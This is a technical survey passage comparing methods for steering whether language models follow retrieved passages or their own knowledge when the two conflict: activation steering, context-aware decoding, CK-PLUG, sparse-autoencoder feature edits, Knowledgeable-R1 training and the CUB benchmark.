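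Showing that a model uses a direction requires some evidence from runs without steering. Minder and colleagues measured the component along u while different versions of Llama processed the written instructions. Versions with a larger gap between the values for the two instructions tended to have higher pair accuracy, with a correlation of 0.908. The correlation was above 0.87 in Mistral and Gemma. Together with the patching results, this makes it likely that the instruction normally acts through something close to this direction. However, the measurements compare two explicit instructions, so they don't show that the same component determines which source the model uses when the user names none.

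Gupta and Gupta's direction comes closer to that case. They took the last token's average vector over conflicts in which Qwen2.5-1.5B followed the passage and subtracted its average over conflicts in which the model kept its own answer. All of these prompts contained a passage, so this direction can't simply represent a passage's presence, whereas Lou and colleagues' direction might.

The model followed the passage on 64 of 137 questions that it could answer without one. Adding the direction raised this to 78, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Lou and colleagues' main results used a less strict control, the difference between the averages of two random halves of the data. Those averages are nearly equal, so the vector between them is short unless it is rescaled, and a short vector has little effect in any direction.

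Gupta and Gupta also trained copies of the model to follow passages, then subtracted the direction they had found before the training. In the copy trained with direct preference optimization, 42.5% of replies followed the passage after this subtraction, compared with 70.1% after they subtracted a random vector. In a copy trained on examples of conflicts, the shares were 26.7% and 67.2%. Gupta and Gupta infer that the training mostly strengthened something already in the model. But subtracting the direction brought both copies below the untrained model's 46.7%, so it did more than cancel what training had added. In the first copy, it also raised the share of replies that didn't clearly give one answer from about 27% to 41%.

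The choice of layer matters more in some models than in others. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, Gupta and Gupta's subtraction worked at layer 15 but had no significant effect at layer 21. For Llama3-8B, *REAL* (2025) found that layers 5 and 11 to 16 were useful for steering which source the model uses. Lou and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 10, before the layers where Minder and colleagues found that the instruction reaches the last token. Steering at an early layer can affect every later layer, but if it works before the instruction reaches the last token, it may be changing how the model reads the passage rather than the variable that the instruction sets.

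Lou and colleagues call their direction a useful control axis, not a complete mechanism, because attention heads and feed-forward layers may also contribute. Gupta and Gupta say they can't rule out other directions that they didn't measure. Steering made Qwen2.5-1.5B follow the passage on 78 of the 137 questions, but rewording the prompt to stress the passage did almost as well, with 76, and needed no access to the model's activations. The copy trained with direct preference optimization followed the passage on 104.

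## Other ways to shift the balance, compared

Steering along a single direction requires access to a model's internal vectors. A developer who can read only the model's token probabilities can still shift the balance by changing decoding, the step that picks the next token from those probabilities. Other methods edit more specific parts of the internal vectors or retrain the model.

### Comparing predictions with and without the document

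Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding. For every token, the model runs once on the full prompt and once on the question without the document. The program then gives each candidate token y the score

score(y) = p(y | document, question)^(1+a) / p(y | question)^a

and rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. Setting a to 0 leaves the model unchanged. A positive a favors tokens that the document made more likely, and a negative a favors the model's closed-book answer.

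Suppose the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" 0.4 with the document, and 0.05 and 0.95 without it. With a = 1, Lyon scores 0.6²/0.05 = 7.2 and Paris scores 0.4²/0.95 ≈ 0.17, so Lyon's probability rises to about 98%. With a = −0.5, the scores are √(0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17 and √(0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.62, so Paris gets about 78%. At a = −1, the document drops out of the formula, leaving the closed-book probabilities.

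On NQ-Swap, a = 1 raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that matched the altered passage from 9.6% to 37.7%. Its score on the original passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%, presumably because it had often failed to use passages at all. FLAN-T5 11B already answered 85.5% of the original questions correctly, and its score fell to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute this loss to FLAN-T5's earlier training on those questions.

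Newer models show the same loss. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested context-aware decoding on four sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The average score rose by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted the models' knowledge and fell by 2.1 points on ordinary ones. Llama's score on ordinary passages fell by 6.2 points.

The formula favors tokens that are unlikely without the document, which puts an answer the model would already give at a disadvantage. Llama was given a passage containing "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice" and asked who plays Zoey in *I Love You, Man*. It answered correctly without context-aware decoding, but answered "Zooey Rice" with it. Suppose the passage lowered the probability of "Rashida Jones" from 90% to 80% and raised that of "Zooey Rice" from 0.1% to 10%. With a = 1, their scores would be about 0.7 and 10, so the model would choose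 the wrong answer.

Removing the document also changes the instruction that refers to it, so Lee and colleagues changed one at a time. They either swapped the passage for one from another question or told the model to ignore the passage instead of using it. Swapping the passage lowered the log-probability of the model's chosen tokens about 22 times as much as changing the instruction (the median across models). But the instruction mattered mostly in conflicts. Its effect was 59% smaller with the original passages than with the altered, conflicting ones, while the passage's effect was 31% smaller.

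Their own method therefore contrasts the full prompt with each altered prompt separately, and gives the instruction twice the weight of the passage. It gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but took 3.1 times as long to generate an answer. A stricter instruction to follow the passage even when it contradicts the model's own knowledge gained 3.4 points on NQ-Swap with no extra runs, and adding the decoding method gained another 6.5.

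In all these tests, repeating a false passage counts as success. Lee and colleagues warn that a system using their method should first check any passages from sources it does not control.

### Adjusting only the tokens in conflict

Context-aware decoding changes the probabilities of every token, including those that carry no fact. CK-PLUG, which Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, developed, first looks for signs of a conflict. It uses entropy, which is low when a model strongly favors one token and high when it is undecided. The test is

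Confidence Gain = (entropy without the document) − (entropy with the document)

A negative value means that the document made the model less certain. In the Lyon example, entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.97 bits, so the gain is −0.68 and CK-PLUG steps in. It scores each token as

α · log p₀ + (1 − α) · log(p₁/p₀)

where p₀ is the token's probability without the document and p₁ its probability with it. To keep out absurd choices, it considers only tokens that rank near the top on one of the two terms. Exponentiating and rescaling the scores gives the new probabilities. With α = 1, the closed-book probabilities return and Paris gets 95%. With α = 0, Lyon gets about 97%. With α = 0.5, the formula reduces to the square root of p₁, which puts Lyon at 55% and leaves the order of the tokens unchanged.

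On search questions with swapped names, Llama3-8B's memorization ratio was 43.5% without CK-PLUG, 9.9% at α = 0 and 71.9% at α = 1. (The abstract gives the baseline as 42.1%, which is the paper's figure for α = 0.5.) Detecting conflicts first was essential. With detection, 82% to 87% of replies contained one of the two candidate answers, about the same as for the unmodified model. When Bi and colleagues skipped detection and adjusted every token at α = 0, only 53.8% of replies did.

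However, the detector can miss the false documents that mislead the model most. If a false document raised the probability of Lyon to 99%, entropy would fall from 0.29 to 0.08 bits. With the threshold at zero, CK-PLUG would detect no conflict and leave Lyon as the answer, even at α = 1.

CK-PLUG also has an automatic mode, which sets α to the entropy with the document divided by the sum of the two entropies. In the Lyon example, α is 0.77 and Paris gets about 82%. With a zero threshold, CK-PLUG acts only when the document has raised the entropy, so α is always above 0.5 and this mode can only push the model toward its own knowledge. On six ordinary retrieval tasks with four models, it improved 20 of the 24 scores and slightly lowered the other four. Most gains were under 2 points.

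### Editing features inside the model

A single number in the residual stream usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so editing it has side effects. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network meant to separate these concepts. It converts the residual stream vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and learns to rebuild the vector from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature with its own direction in the residual stream. Ideally, a feature is active only when one recognizable thing, such as a place name, is present. The autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B have about 131,000 features per layer.

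SpARE, the method in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, uses these features to steer the model toward the passage or its own knowledge. It collects cases where the two conflict and selects the features whose activity best predicts whether the model followed the passage or kept its own answer. To push the model toward its own knowledge, it removes features linked to the passage and adds those linked to the model's own answer.

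The size of each edit depends on how active the feature already is. Suppose a passage-linked feature averages 3 when the model follows passages but is now at 2. SpARE removes only 2, because a feature can't go below zero. If a feature linked to the model's own answer averages 4 and is now at 1, SpARE adds 3. It then multiplies these changes by a chosen strength and applies them to the original vector. SpARE needs both removal and addition, because only removing features left the model unable to give either answer, and only adding them worked worse than not steering.

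The table gives the percentage of Llama3-8B's answers that exactly matched the target. "Examples in the prompt" means worked examples in which the answer came from the desired source. The last row shows results for SpARE applied to layers chosen by *REAL*.

| Method | NQ-Swap, own answer | NQ-Swap, passage's answer | MacNoise, own answer | MacNoise, passage's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 26.6 | 42.7 | 19.0 | 69.4 |
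| Context-aware decoding | 33.7 | 65.7 | 28.6 | 78.7 |
| Examples in the prompt | 43.7 | 73.4 | 29.5 | 51.8 |
| SpARE | 47.5 | 77.7 | 30.7 | 92.2 |
| SpARE with REAL's layers | 49.3 | 80.2 | 32.6 | 92.8 |

Before REAL, SpARE did best in both directions, but examples in the prompt achieved most of SpARE's gain on three of the four measures without access to the model's internals. On the fourth, the examples made the model follow the passage less. Every method was also worse at restoring the model's own answer than at promoting the passage's. Context-aware decoding was especially weak at restoring the model's answer, probably because values of a between −1 and 0 only move the model back toward its closed-book probabilities.

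REAL trains a small network for each layer to compress the layer's activity into a short code, then measures how well the codes separate the two kinds of behavior. This takes about three minutes per layer. REAL keeps the layers that score above 88%, which adds three to the four that SpARE used. The resulting gains of 0.6 to 2.5 points are close to the reported margins of error.

Choosing fewer features may matter more. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that some single features steered Gemma-2-9B better than SpARE's whole set. They strengthened each candidate feature and recorded which others became more active. They then kept the features that many others activated, in the layer where steering worked best and earlier layers. This left eight features for Gemma.

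They tested the method on cases where three models had kept their own answer despite the passage. On average, steering made the models switch in 66.8% of cases, compared with 56.7% for SpARE. More than half of this advantage came from one combination, Gemma on MacNoise, where SpARE had edited the wrong layers. The reduction in side effects was more consistent. On passages that contradicted nothing and that the models already followed almost perfectly, average accuracy fell to 84.9% with SpARE but only to 96.6% with the smaller set.

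The usual ranking of features may also leave out useful ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering after adding low-ranked features that resemble the top-ranked ones.

Zhang and colleagues steer the model only toward the passage, which they assume it should follow. Their method needs autoencoders for consecutive layers, and they found no suitable set for models with 70 billion parameters or more. JuICE, which rescales attention heads, needs no autoencoder but requires access to the model's internals.

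### Training a model to choose

Training can build a preference into the parameters, so the model needs no extra computation when it answers. But a model trained to follow documents may also follow false ones. In Gupta and Gupta's experiment, for example, preference training to follow passages made a small model give up more of the answers it already had.

Rewarding correct answers instead of compliance avoids teaching that habit directly, but it may not teach the model when to ignore a document. In ordinary reinforcement learning with retrieval, the model writes several answers to a question with a passage in the prompt, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. If a false passage misleads the model every time, all the answers score zero, and the model learns nothing from that question because no answer is better than the rest.

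*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) addresses this problem with a training method called Knowledgeable-R1. The model answers each question both with and without the retrieved passage. The training program then calculates how probable the closed-book answers would be with the passage in the prompt, and compares their rewards with those of the answers that used it. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

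Suppose a passage is false, all four answers that used it are wrong, and two of four closed-book answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct closed-book answer has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.6, so the model learns to give the correct answer even when the false passage is present. For closed-book answers, the method multiplies negative advantages by a factor between 0.01 and 1. This keeps the model from abandoning its own knowledge merely because most training passages are helpful.

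On one set of questions with false passages, the model's accuracy was 25.8% when prompted with only the question and 8.1% when the passage was included. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the passage raised the 8.1% to 19.7%, so the passage misled the model less often, but accuracy was still lower than without the passage. Knowledgeable-R1 reached 37.3%. Some of its advantage may come from better recall, because it also trains the model on questions without passages, while the 25.8% is for the untrained model. The paper reports no loss of accuracy when the passages were entirely correct.

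This method always rewards the right answer to the question, so it doesn't specifically train a model to report a false document accurately when a user asks only what the document says.

### Access, direction and cost

The table compares the methods by what a developer must be able to read or change.

| Method | Access needed | Direction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording or examples | The prompt | Both | A longer prompt |
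| Context-aware decoding | Token probabilities | Both, weaker toward own knowledge | A second run for each token |
| Separate contrasts for passage and instruction | Token probabilities | Tested toward the passage | About three times the generation time |
| CK-PLUG | Token probabilities | Both | A second run for each token |
| SpARE | Internal vectors | Both, weaker toward own knowledge | Autoencoders for the chosen layers |
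| Key paths | Internal vectors | Toward the passage | Autoencoders and a search for features |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | Parameters | Set during training | Training, on eight H100 GPUs in the study |

### Testing methods on documents they weren't designed for

Most of these results come from tests that suit the method's purpose. For a broader comparison, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CUB*, ran seven methods on three datasets. Their first version covered nine models, from GPT-2 XL to the 111-billion-parameter Command A, and a later one added GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The methods were:

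- fine-tuning on a mixture of relevant, irrelevant, conflicting and empty contexts;
- the best of 12 prompts for each dataset;
- separate model calls that checked the passage's relevance and the answer's faithfulness to it;
- Jin and colleagues' removal of attention heads, used once to favor context and once to favor parametric knowledge;
- two relatives of context-aware decoding, one that acts on detected conflicts (COIECD) and one that weights the two predictions by their entropy (ACD).

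The benchmark doesn't include SpARE, CK-PLUG or the original form of context-aware decoding.

Each passage supported the right answer, conflicted with the model's knowledge, or was irrelevant. A model scored a point for giving the answer in a supporting or conflicting passage. If the passage was irrelevant, the model scored a point for keeping its closed-book answer, even if that answer was wrong.

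No method did well on all three kinds of passage. Removing heads to favor context helped with conflicts but made models worse at ignoring irrelevant passages. ACD did the reverse. The separate relevance checks helped with irrelevant passages but did little for the others. Prompting was fairly stable across all three. On the two realistic datasets, the average gain over the unmodified models was close to zero, even though Hagström and colleagues tuned the methods' settings for each dataset. On one of these datasets, which pairs questions from Google searches with Wikipedia passages, fine-tuning did bring Qwen2.5-7B up to the level of the unmodified 32B model.

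On the third dataset, CounterFact, prompting, fine-tuning and removing heads to favor context brought every model to a perfect score with conflicting contexts. None of these methods came close to this on the realistic datasets. A CounterFact context is a single short statement with one fact changed, such as Obama's birthplace, and the model only has to complete the same statement. A method that only strengthens copying can therefore score perfectly. The Wikipedia passages, by contrast, contain other plausible answers. DRUID, the fact-checking set, asks whether real web evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient, so there is no answer to copy.

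CUB also has gaps. Fewer than 20 of DRUID's 4,302 test examples (0.4%) have irrelevant evidence, so the results for that case are weak evidence. More importantly, the scoring always rewards a model for following a conflicting passage, even though many of these passages are false because the researchers swapped the names in them. CUB therefore measures how well a method separates relevant passages from irrelevant ones, but not whether it can reject a relevant passage that is wrong.

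### Deciding when to turn the control

Anyone who uses one of these controls also has to decide when to adjust it, because the right value of a or α depends on what the user asks for and whether the document is true.

The user's request is in the prompt, so a model can learn to use it to set the control, as Minder and colleagues' fine-tuned model did. Judging whether the document is true is harder. A rise in entropy or an internal sign of conflict can show that the document conflicts with what the model learned in training, but not which is right. In *ClashEval*, the model's confidence was only a partial guide. Deciding which is right usually takes other evidence, such as the document's date or a second independent source.

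A developer who can't judge each document may still know roughly what the search tool returns. Hagström and colleagues suggest choosing ACD if the tool often returns irrelevant pages. In Lee and colleagues' averages, context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on passages that contradicted the model and lost 2.1 on ordinary ones. At those rates, it would help overall only if more than about 21% of passages contradicted the model and users wanted the passage's answer in those cases. If the contradicting passages were false and users wanted the truth, it would make answers worse on both kinds of passage.

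Users of closed models usually have fewer options, because they can change only the prompt and the material supplied with it. They can reword the request, add examples, filter documents and stored memories, or ask the model in a separate call whether a passage is relevant. Prompting gave steady results in CUB, so they may not be at much of a disadvantage when they don't know in advance what kind of document the search will return.
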